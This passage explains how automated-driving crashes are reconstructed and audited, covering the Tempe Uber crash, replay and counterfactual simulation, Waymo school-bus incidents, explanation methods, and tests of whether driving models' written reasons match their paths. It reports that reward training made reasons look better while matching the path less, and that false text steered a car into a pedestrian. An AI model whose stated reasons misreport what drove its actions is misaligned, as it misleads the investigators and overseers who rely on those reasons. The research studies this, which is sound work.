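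Four days after the crash, the police tested how far away a driver could see a person at the site. An officer similar in height to the woman and wearing similar dark clothes stood with a bicycle along her likely path while a colleague drove the same SUV towards the officer at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet. The woman had been 350 feet from the SUV when the ADS first detected her, and nothing had blocked the operator's view.

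The test was easier than real driving, because the officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for. But the margin was wide enough to support the NTSB's view that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Camera images from a DSSAD could be as misleading at night as Uber's video.

### What a minimal recorder would have missed

A recorder that met only the requirements of UN Regulation 157 would have contained very little of this evidence.

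| Finding in Tempe | Evidence | In a minimal DSSAD? |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS was in control until 0.02 seconds before impact | ADS log | Only to about a second |
| It detected the woman at 5.6 seconds | ADS log and a playback of the sensor data | No |
| Its label for her kept changing | ADS log and playback | No |
| Each change discarded her tracking history | Description of the design, and the predictions in the log | No |
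| It suppressed braking for a second | Description of the design, and the ADS log | No |
| The operator was looking down | Video from inside the car | No |
| Her phone was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records | No |
| An attentive operator could have seen the woman | Sight test, and positions from the ADS log | No |

The minimal recorder would have logged the activation of the ADS 19 minutes before the crash, its deactivation when the operator turned the wheel, and the collision if the car detected it. The last two entries might have shared a timestamp, with the deactivation first. On that evidence alone, a person would appear to have been driving when the SUV hit the woman, although the operator had taken over only 0.02 seconds earlier. The log would also have had no entry for emergency braking, so an auditor might have assumed that the ADS had not detected the woman.

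A recorder under the June 2026 rules would do much better, because its seven seconds of images and object data before a collision would cover the whole period from the first detection. But an auditor would still need the design documents to learn why the software kept losing track of her movement and why it did not brake.

### Replaying the software

In a fixed-input replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the software, and the data stay the same whatever the software does. This works well for testing what the perception system detects, but it becomes misleading once the software brakes or steers differently from the car in the recording. If the software brakes at 7 m/s² where the recorded car held its speed, the car should be 3.5 metres further back than the recorded images show after one second, and 14 metres after two.

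In a reactive replay, a simulator moves the car according to the new commands and generates matching sensor data. Simulated drivers and pedestrians can also respond to the car. Engineers can then follow the consequences of a different decision, but the result depends on how well they have modelled the brakes, the sensors and the people.

After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. Replaying the recorded data is enough to test the recognition, because the car would not yet have begun to behave differently. To work out what would have happened after braking began, Uber would have needed a model of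 the car's movement.

The newer version kept the tracking history when a label changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed braking. Because it included all these changes at once, the result does not show which one mattered most. Engineers could find out by testing the changes one at a time.

#### Why a replay can diverge

Even the original software may not make the same decision twice, partly because of thread timing. A driving system runs many programs at once, and they often use whichever message arrived last. On a different computer, a lidar sweep may arrive just before a camera image instead of just after it. Uber's system prioritized sensors partly by how recent their observations were. A delay of a few milliseconds could therefore have changed the woman's label, and the system would then have discarded her tracking history.

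Parallel arithmetic can also make a replay differ from the original run. Graphics processors add many numbers at once, not always in the same order, and round each result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Adding another 1 changes nothing. But if the processor adds the two 1s first, the total is 16,777,218. Such differences are usually harmless, but they can change a label when "bicycle" and "other" have almost equal scores.

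A replay may also lack information that the software held in memory. If engineers started a replay of the Tempe crash 3 seconds before impact, the software would have no record of where the woman had been before that. To avoid this, they can start the replay earlier, or the recorder can save the software's internal state at regular intervals. They also need the original map, settings and calibration.

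Small differences can grow in a reactive replay. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that its outputs keep influencing what the sensors detect next. A car that brakes one cycle later gets a slightly different view of the road, which can change its later decisions.

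#### Measuring the divergence

Before testing any change, engineers should replay the unchanged software many times and compare the results with the car's log. They can measure how often the labels match, how far apart the object positions are, and how much the timing of the brake command varies.

In the late stop, the car issued its brake command 0.9 seconds before impact. Suppose that in 50 replays of the same software, the command came between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds before impact. If a modified version brakes at 1.5 seconds, the change clearly had an effect, but if it brakes at 1.0 seconds, the difference could be chance.

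If the log shows the brake command at 0.9 seconds but all 50 replays put it at 1.2 seconds, the replay is consistent but wrong. It is missing something, and engineers have to find out what before they can rely on the results. They can narrow the search by feeding the logged object list straight into the planner. If the planner then brakes at 0.9 seconds, the divergence comes from perception.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives no result for the original software in Uber's simulation, so a reader can't tell how closely the simulation reproduced the crash.

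### Would a different decision have prevented the crash?

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. Investigators can apply the same test to software through counterfactual simulation, in which they change one thing and run the incident again. In simple cases, they can work out the answer with arithmetic instead of a simulation.

In the late stop, suppose that the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 7.5 m/s². From 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the car needs this distance to stop:

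11.1 × 0.3 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 7.5) ≈ 11.6 m

With the same brakes, the car covered about 8.7 metres in the 0.9 seconds between the command and the impact. It needed another 2.9 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 0.26 seconds at full speed, so a command three decision cycles earlier would have stopped it in time.

Saving three cycles in either recognising the cyclist or deciding to brake would have prevented the incident, so both delays pass the but-for test. However, the test can't be used to divide the blame between them.

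A real case can depend on an even smaller difference. Waymo said its car in Santa Monica slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a speed at impact. If Waymo's figures are right and the car was slowing by 7.5 m/s², it needed at most another half a metre to stop. It could have gained that distance by braking about 0.06 seconds earlier, less than one decision cycle at ten cycles a second. Whether it could have braked earlier depends on when the child came into view and when the software first tracked her.

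#### Testing the one-second pause

The one-second pause is the most obvious possible cause of the Tempe collision. According to the logged speeds, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. The table shows its estimated speed at the point of impact if it had braked immediately. The first three estimates allow for the SUV already slowing gently for a turn.

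| Change | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| No pause, but Uber's original braking limits | About 31 mph |
| No pause, and braking that builds up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| No pause, and the hardest braking the road allowed, at once | Stops less than 2 metres short |

The last row uses the police estimate that the SUV could slow by an average of 0.92 g there. Braking force takes time to build up, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the margin. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made the impact less severe but probably not prevented it, because the software's limits left too little time to brake. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the braking build up four times as fast.

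The earlier failure to predict the woman's path mattered more. Four seconds before impact, the SUV was more than 75 metres away and could have stopped in about 29 metres by braking at 7 m/s².

### How the answer depends on other people

If a car could have stopped well short of a pedestrian, what the pedestrian would have done hardly matters. Otherwise, the reconstruction's conclusion can depend on an assumption about the pedestrian's behaviour that nobody can check.

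Volvo's emergency braking system was not active in Tempe because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The NTSB reports that the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

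In those 17 simulations, the SUV slowed down enough for the woman to walk clear. Each simulation assumed that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. But the video shows her looking towards the SUV about a second before impact. If seeing the SUV brake had made her stop, it might have hit her in some of the simulations where Volvo counted the collision as avoided. If she had hurried, it might have missed her in all 20.

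The simulations also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The 20 variations were not necessarily equally likely, so 17 out of 20 does not mean the system had an 85% chance of preventing the crash.

The same difficulty arises in the late stop if the car brakes only one cycle earlier. It still can't stop in time, but it arrives about 0.09 seconds later. A cyclist riding at 4 m/s would be about 35 centimetres further across the road by then:

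- If the car originally clipped the front wheel, it would now hit the bicycle more squarely.
- If it originally clipped the back wheel, it might now miss.
- If the cyclist braked on hearing the car, the result would depend on how quickly they stopped.

Salako and Muhammad warn that counterfactual simulation depends on the model and may not give a definitive answer. They describe earlier research that used data from public roads to work out where an automated car would have gone without an intervention, and modelled how other road users might have responded. Investigators should test a range of plausible responses and report the point at which the outcome changes, because a finding such as "the car would have missed her unless she stopped" is more informative than a single simulated result.

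### A wrong answer in Austin

The American safety regulator, NHTSA, learned of Waymo's problem with school buses through the press. The notice that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists one incident, from a media report about a car in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. Waymo recalled its software in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could move off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars had already received an update.

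In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, an updated car passed a school bus in what looked like the same way. The NTSB recounts the car's exchange with the remote assistant, which no camera on the street could have captured. The exchange shows that the software had identified a possible school bus before the assistant wrongly answered "No".

Four other vehicles had driven past the bus before the assistant replied. The NTSB does not say whether they influenced the reply or what the assistant could see.

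It is also unclear whether the car would have waited if the answer had been "Yes". Engineers could test this by replaying the incident with only the answer changed. If the car still moved off early, correcting the answer would not have removed the fault behind the recall. If it waited, the wrong answer would be a but-for cause of the car moving off early.

One wrong answer can't explain the wider pattern. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 9 November, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. To separate the causes,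 investigators need to know whether the car requested help in each incident and what answer it received.

### Automated searches for a cause

Finding a cause by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate parts of the work. Shaw and colleagues found much less research on tracing faults in driving systems than on detecting them.

Methods for debugging ordinary software are hard to apply to driving systems. One method compares the code that runs in successful tests with the code that runs in failed ones. In a driving system, the same code runs many times in a single scenario, and it is hard to tell which run was wrong. Another method repeats a failed test with parts of the input removed until only the parts that cause the failure remain. This works only if the failure is repeatable, so engineers first need to measure how much repeated tests diverge.

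ACAV, a tool that Sun, Poskitt and colleagues presented in 2024, analyses recordings of accidents involving Apollo, an open-source driving system. It first discards the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident, then uses safety rules to find the critical moments and identifies the events that led to them. It identified causal events in about 94% of 110 simulated accidents. The researchers also added faults to Apollo and collected 1,206 more recordings. ACAV correctly identified the cause in about 96% of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults.

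Those tests had known answers, which real investigations lack. They also covered only one driving system, in simulation. The tool could help investigators decide where to look first, but they would still have to check its answer against physical evidence.

#### Sorting out several impacts

In *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used AI on the problem of choosing the right record from a car's crash recorder (EDR). When a car hits another vehicle and then a barrier, the recorder may save several overlapping records, some of which may be mislabeled or empty. An investigator who picks the wrong one could mistake what the driver did after the first impact for what happened before it.

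The researchers used 277 real crashes in which a car rear-ended a slowing vehicle. One AI model read the crash report and a diagram of the scene and wrote an account of the crash. A second model compared that account with data from the vehicles' event data recorders. It had to identify which vehicle struck the other and which record from each vehicle was closest to the first impact. The researchers gave it rules for discarding unrelated records and handling missing ones.

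The study tried three models in the second role and ran each crash five times with each model. All 4,155 runs gave the correct answer. On the 39 crashes where at least one impact had produced several records, two human researchers, working separately, got 92% of their answers right. They took about six and a half minutes per crash, while the AI took between 23 and 44 seconds. In a separate test, removing the rules reduced the AI's accuracy from 99.7% to 96.5%.

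The perfect score calls for some caution because the same two researchers agreed on the correct answers to the 39 difficult crashes, and neither had formal training in crash reconstruction. Repeated runs on the same crash are not independent, so *n* in the earlier 3/*n* rule is the number of crashes. With no errors in 39 crashes, the rule gives 95% confidence only that the error rate on such crashes is below about 8%. The system also only identifies the right record and does not determine why a crash happened.

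One of its rules that would be useful to any investigator is that time zero in an EDR file is when the trigger fired, which may not be when the vehicles touched. In Tempe, no airbag deployed, but the Volvo tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the first impact, when it hit the woman a second time and its system detected an apparent road departure. If a five-second recording had ended at that moment, it would have covered only the last 3.3 seconds before the first impact.

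### Stating the findings

The NTSB used different wording for findings of different strength. It stated as fact that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It said that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that drug use had "possibly" affected the woman's judgment. It could not determine how she had reached the median. A short communication delay also kept it from determining whether the SUV had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

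Numerical findings need a margin of error and a list of assumptions. For the late stop, an investigator might write: "The ADS issued the brake command 0.9 ± 0.05 seconds before impact. A command 0.3 seconds earlier would have stopped the car before it reached the cyclist, assuming the brakes responded within 0.3 seconds and then slowed the car at 7.5 m/s²." A reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and repeat the calculation.

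The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing causes. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video of its operators. Investigators learned this from Uber's staff and documents, because the car's log could not show how the company had decided to test it.

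## Explaining decisions made by neural networks

In Tempe, investigators could explain why the software kept losing track of the woman's movement because Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded it. An end-to-end network contains no such rule, so even if an auditor replayed a late stop exactly, the replay would not show why the network braked late.

Engineers can produce an explanation in several ways, but it is harder to find out whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, repeats a warning that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. For example, "The car slowed for the cyclist" is plausible whenever a cyclist is in view, even if the network was reacting to a parked van.

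The times in this table are rough estimates for a network that takes about 50 ms per decision, except those in the last row, which come from published measurements.

| Method | What it gives | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved intermediate outputs | Objects, candidate paths and their scores | Almost none |
| Heat map | The pixels that influenced an output | About 0.1 seconds, or many seconds if engineers cover the image patch by patch |
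| Probe | Whether the internal numbers contain a particular fact | Under a millisecond |
| Concept layer | Named values from which the network computes the path | Almost none, but engineers have to build it into the network |
| Changed input | Whether the decision depends on one thing in the scene | At least 50 ms, plus the time to edit the images |
| Written reasons | A sentence or more of text | From under 0.1 seconds to several seconds |

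### Looking inside the network

Saved outputs require the least extra work because the software has already computed them. Suppose a vehicle stops late for a cyclist, and the record shows that the network scored a hard stop at 0.41 and a smoother path at 0.44. An auditor would learn that the choice was close, but not what in the scene lowered the hard stop's score. The list of detected objects may not explain the choice either, because the path may not depend on it. If the planner reads the list, engineers can delete the cyclist from it and run the planner again. If the path stays the same, the cyclist's entry did not affect it.

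A heat map colours the pixels that influenced an output. One kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another is made by covering one patch of the image at a time and rerunning the network. With 400 patches and 50 ms per run, this takes 20 seconds, so engineers would do it only after an incident.

A common test of a heat map is its infidelity, the gap between the changes it predicts and the changes that occur:

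infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the image, s is the network's score for braking, I is what the tester removes from the image, and φ is the heat map. φ·I is the drop in the score that the map predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Suppose a map predicts that removing the van would lower the braking score by 0.3 and removing the cyclist would lower it by 0.5. If the actual drops are 0.1 and 0.6, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01. The infidelity is their mean, 0.025, and would be zero if the map predicted both drops exactly.

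An auditor can run this test without seeing inside the network, because it needs only the scores for the original and altered images. The result depends on what the tester removes and what replaces it. Infidelity is one of several criteria, and they do not always agree, as the title of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) indicates. Another test changes the network's internal numbers and checks whether the map changes, as it should. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats passing such a test as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the image influenced the score, so a bright patch over the cyclist does not show whether the network responded to it as a cyclist or just as a dark moving shape.

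A probe is a small model that engineers train to read one fact from the network's internal numbers, such as whether a cyclist is ahead. If a probe detected the cyclist 2 seconds before impact but the car braked only 0.9 seconds before, the delay would seem to lie in planning rather than perception. But a network can carry information it never uses. To check whether the network used this information, engineers have to alter the numbers that represent the cyclist and see whether the car's path changes.

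A concept layer makes it easier to test whether something in the scene affected the car's path. The network has to summarise the scene in a few named values, such as "cyclist in path: 0.8", and compute the car's path from those values alone. Engineers can set the 0.8 to zero and see whether the car's path changes. However, the car may drive worse if the list of concepts omits something important. The values can also come to encode other information during training, so that the "cyclist in path" value no longer represents only the presence of a cyclist.

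### Removing the cyclist

In the most direct experiment, described in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from recorded camera images and ran driving models on the edited images. They chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, because a shadow left on the road could still reveal the object. Five people rated samples of the tool's output, giving an average of 4.61 out of 5. The researchers also checked the edited images by hand and discarded those with visible flaws.

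Engineers could do the same with the late stop. If the brake command disappears every time they erase the cyclist, the cyclist caused the braking. Other edits might explain why it came late. If the car brakes half a second earlier when engineers brighten the images, the dusk contributed to the delay. They would need to repeat each run with the same random settings, or they could mistake ordinary variation between replays for an effect.

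Edited images can also mislead. If a cyclist is edited out of an image, the network may react to the faint smear left behind, since its training included no such smears. Small, realistic edits give stronger evidence than large ones.

### Models that write their reasons

Some newer driving models produce a written reason along with each path. The best documented are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights anyone can download. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how they work. One part of the model converts camera images into numerical codes, which a language model uses to write a short account of what the car should do and why. A second network then refines random noise, in ten steps, into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. This network uses the internal representation of both the text and the images, so the images can affect the path directly, regardless of the text.

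NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, each lasting 20 seconds. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% when it was driven by a version that produced only paths. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so that difference could be due to chance.

In NVIDIA's road tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 ms per decision, just fast enough for ten decisions a second. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, that figure was for an RTX Pro 6000, a powerful workstation card. In *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), the same model took 8 to 15 seconds per sample on an older data-centre chip. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, took 717 ms in the FlashDrive tests before it was sped up. Hardware, software and the length of the text can all affect these times, so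 a latency figure is of little use without those details.

The newest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026. NVIDIA reports that it has 34 billion parameters (internal values learned in training) and accepts images from up to seven cameras. In 913 simulated scenes, it scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, where the score is roughly the number of kilometres between departures from the road or close encounters. The ranges overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. On a test of driving reasoning, it scored 0.433, up from 0.414, but the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

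NVIDIA suggests using the large model to train compact ones that run inside the car. An auditor should be careful with any text from the large model, because the compact model made the decision. The compact model also may not inherit the link between text and path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that a faster model may keep the driving improvements gained from training on written reasons but lose the faithfulness of those reasons.

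### Does the text match the path?

The simplest check is to compare what the car does with what the text says. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. They first judged the text without looking at the path. A third of the texts were unreliable, usually because they cited something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The text was reliable in 40 of 52 cases about following another car, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

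Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path, so only 74 of the 150 pairs (49%) had both a reliable text and a path that matched it. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the share could be higher in everyday driving. One person labelled most of the pairs. The mismatches were still useful as warnings, since seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

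Yu and colleagues then tried to detect the mismatches automatically. One checker matched fixed phrases to movements. The others gave an AI model the text, the path and the car's position relative to its lane.

| Checker | Median time | Mismatches found, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 0.002 seconds | 9 | 13 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.1 seconds | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 seconds | 21 | 7 |
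| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 seconds | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not timed | 21 | 4 |

Only the first two models come close to keeping up with ten decisions a second, and each is the least accurate by some measure. Speed hardly matters after an incident, so an investigator could use the slower models to search hours of driving for suspicious pairs.

Manalu and colleagues found what looks like a much worse mismatch. They took cases in which the text described a planned move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. The path of AutoVLA, another driving model, matched in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings.

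The measure may underrate Alpamayo, however, because it ignores bends in the road. In one of Yu's examples, the text described the car as nudging left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right. The lane curved right, and the car had moved left within it. A path's endpoint is a good guide to a turn at a junction but a poor one to a small movement within a lane. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests many of its announcements were about turns.

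Training can widen the gap between the reasons a driving model gives and the path it plans. NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 for writing reasons that another AI model graded highly. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of reasons that matched the path fell from 62% to 53%. When NVIDIA also rewarded reasons that matched the path, the share rose to 85% and the grade stayed at 4.5, so someone reading only the reasons could not have told the two versions apart.

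### Does the text cause the path?

A network's written explanation may match its decision without having influenced it. For example, the same image of a cyclist could lead one part of the network to write "slow down" and another to brake, without either part affecting the other. To test whether the explanation influences the decision, researchers replace only the text and check whether the decision changes.

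In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test whether the text a model generates affects how it drives. As a control, they put each model's own text back in, which did not change its driving. They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 text describing a stopped car while it drove along an empty road. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. When the text described a pedestrian instead, the difference was 15 metres. The meaning of the words clearly affected the driving.

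A model called ORION gave the opposite result. Its text agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. The text affected ORION's path, but not through its meaning. One piece of text that made ORION brake shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on recordings of real driving. They reversed the decision in the text, swapped in a decision from another scene, or deleted the text. Because any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also compared each effect with that of blanking out the cameras.

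Changing the meaning of the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION reacted about five times as strongly to missing or meaningless text as to a changed meaning. The two studies therefore agree that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text and ORION does not. Nguyen's team expects its own figures for Alpamayo to be upper bounds, because the model was trained on real video and the simulator's unfamiliar images probably gave the text more influence.

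Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did. So although a false sentence can steer the car, on an ordinary drive the car would probably have followed much the same path without any text. Evidence that a sentence can change a decision therefore does not show that the sentence produced a particular decision.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested natural disturbances instead, adding fog, darkness, glare or sensor noise to 1,996 recorded scenes and running Alpamayo-R1 on each version. When the model's stated reason changed, its path shifted 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. A sudden change in the stated reason is therefore a good warning sign. It is weaker evidence that the reason causes the path to change, because fog can disturb the two separately. The researchers also counted a single different word as a change in the reason.

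*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. The team compared Alpamayo models before and after a later stage of training on 200 samples. The paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a planner with a second model that checks five links, including those from scene to description, from justification to decision, and from decision to path. The new planner responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare changes in a scene. The team also shows that such checks cannot establish whether a model's reasoning is faithful, because a model that computes its path some other way could also pass them all by adding a consistent explanation.

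A model's ability to answer questions about cause and effect does not help much in explaining its decisions. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not produce better paths when the researchers changed the scene.

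Making text more faithful can reduce safety. Text can explain a crash only if it controls the car, and a mistake in that text can then cause a crash. In Nguyen's simulator, the team gave Alpamayo 1.5 text saying the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped without the false text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

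### A checker that anyone can recompute

A company can also leave the network unexplained and put a simple, separate monitor beside it. Salako and Muhammad describe a design in which the network proposes a path, the monitor allows it or intervenes, and a selector then uses either the network's path or a fallback that brings the car to a safer state. Each entry in their invented log records the car's speed, its distance from the nearest relevant object, the closing speed and the monitor's decision. In one entry, the monitor allowed a car travelling at 14.5 m/s to continue when it was 20.9 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 m/s. The predefined rule required an intervention, so an analyst counts this as a missed hazard.

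Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, provides rules of this kind. Its best-known formula gives the safe distance behind another car in the worst case it allows for. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and only then starts to brake:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

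Here v is the speed of the car behind, t its response time, a its acceleration during that time and b its braking. The speed of the car in front is u and its braking is B. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking ahead of 8 m/s²:

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, when its speed has reached 21.5 m/s. The third is its stopping distance from that speed, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead.

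If the log shows a gap of 38 metres and the verdict "safe", an auditor with a calculator can see that the checker was wrong. The log needs only the two speeds, the gap, the verdict and the settings. The safe distance depends heavily on the settings. It falls to 24 metres if the company assumes that its car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, and rises to 63 metres if the response time is one second instead of half a second.

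The following-distance rule does not cover the late stop, in which the cyclist crossed the car's path. A checker could instead compare the distance to the crossing point with the 11.6 metres the car needed to stop. If it ran ten times a second, it would have measured 12.0 metres at 1.2 seconds before impact and let the car continue. At the next check, it would have measured 10.9 metres and intervened, too late to prevent the collision. The rule needed an extra margin of 1.1 metres, the distance the car travels between checks. An auditor could find this flaw from the log alone, without knowing anything about the network.

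Such a rule does not explain why the network let the gap shrink, or why it chose one safe path over another. Its result also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the perception system put the car ahead at 50 metres when it was at 38, the checker would return "safe", and every recalculation from the same data would give the same result. The auditor still needs camera images or data from another sensor to check the distance.

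A simple rule can also miss most unsafe paths. Yu and colleagues tested a checker that raised an alarm when another road user was within about two seconds' travel. It flagged four of nine unsafe paths and 33 of 91 safe ones. One of the unsafe paths turned left into a kerb, a hazard that no rule about distances between road users would detect. A useful checker needs many rules, and each added rule makes its result harder to recompute by hand.

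### Reasons or behaviour

People who would judge only behaviour point out that the law requires a car to stop for a school bus, whatever happens inside its software. The same test works for hand-written code, a neural network and a human driver, and no company can pass it by producing better explanations. NVIDIA's experiment with rewards shows that relying on explanations is a real risk, since a model trained only to give better reasons became less accurate at describing its driving.

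Those who want networks to give reasons reply that tests cover only the situations someone thought of. For example, a network might stop for cyclists only because of their bright jackets. It would pass every test in which cyclists wore them, but fail to stop for a cyclist without one. Requirements can also be wrong, as Uber's one-second pause showed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that when a model states its reasons, engineers can question and audit it in ways that are impossible with a black box. NVIDIA says that the stated reasons help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in the planned path.

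Much of this disagreement disappears once the audit's purpose is clear. A court or regulator can decide whether a car broke a rule from its behaviour alone, provided that a rule covers the case. Engineers need to know the cause to judge whether a repair will work or whether the same fault could appear on another street. The evidence so far favours experiments over written reasons for finding that cause. A written reason can suggest which experiment to run first, such as erasing the cyclist from the image or brightening it, but it should carry little weight until someone has run the experiment. The company therefore has to keep a working copy of the exact network and the original images.

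An authority can require different explanations for different audiences. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. It grades a system separately for users, the public, certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers and other advisers in disputes. For users, level 1 requires clear documentation and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask what the system has just done and why. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system provides continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

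The standard defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of a decision. ORION's text probably would not meet that definition, because shuffling the words barely changed its driving. A regulator that uses the levels should therefore ask for a sample of the text and the results of a text-replacement test.

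## Traffic signals, trains, ships and aircraft

A learning traffic signal raises the same questions as a neural network in a car, but it might make one decision a second instead of ten. It also stays in one place, with mains power and usually a network connection. Trains, ships and aircraft have carried recorders for decades, and some of the rules for those recorders require data that car recorders lack.

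### How a signal chooses the next green

Engineers divide the traffic at a junction into phases, which are sets of movements that get a green light together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes the usual ways of timing them. A fixed-time signal follows a preset plan whatever the traffic. An actuated signal uses detectors and simple rules to extend a green while cars keep arriving. An adaptive signal adjusts its timings to current demand.

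Some adaptive signals use a formula that an auditor can recompute. One method, max pressure, subtracts the queue on the road beyond the junction from the queue waiting to enter it. A main road with 12 cars waiting and 4 queuing beyond the junction has a pressure of 8. A side street with 9 cars waiting and a clear road beyond has a pressure of 9, so it gets the green despite its shorter queue, provided both streets discharge cars at the same rate.

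A learning controller uses a neural network instead. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different timings in a simulator and receives a reward for keeping delays short. At the junction, the network takes in the queue lengths, the current phase and the time since the light turned green, then scores options such as extending the green or switching to another phase.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a reinforcement learning controller at one simulated junction with real traffic demand. The controller cut the average delay by 46.3% compared with a fixed-time signal and by 34.4% compared with an actuated one, which implies that actuated control alone cut the delay by about 18%. A learning controller therefore looks better when compared with fixed timing than with the actuated signals that most engineers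 already use.

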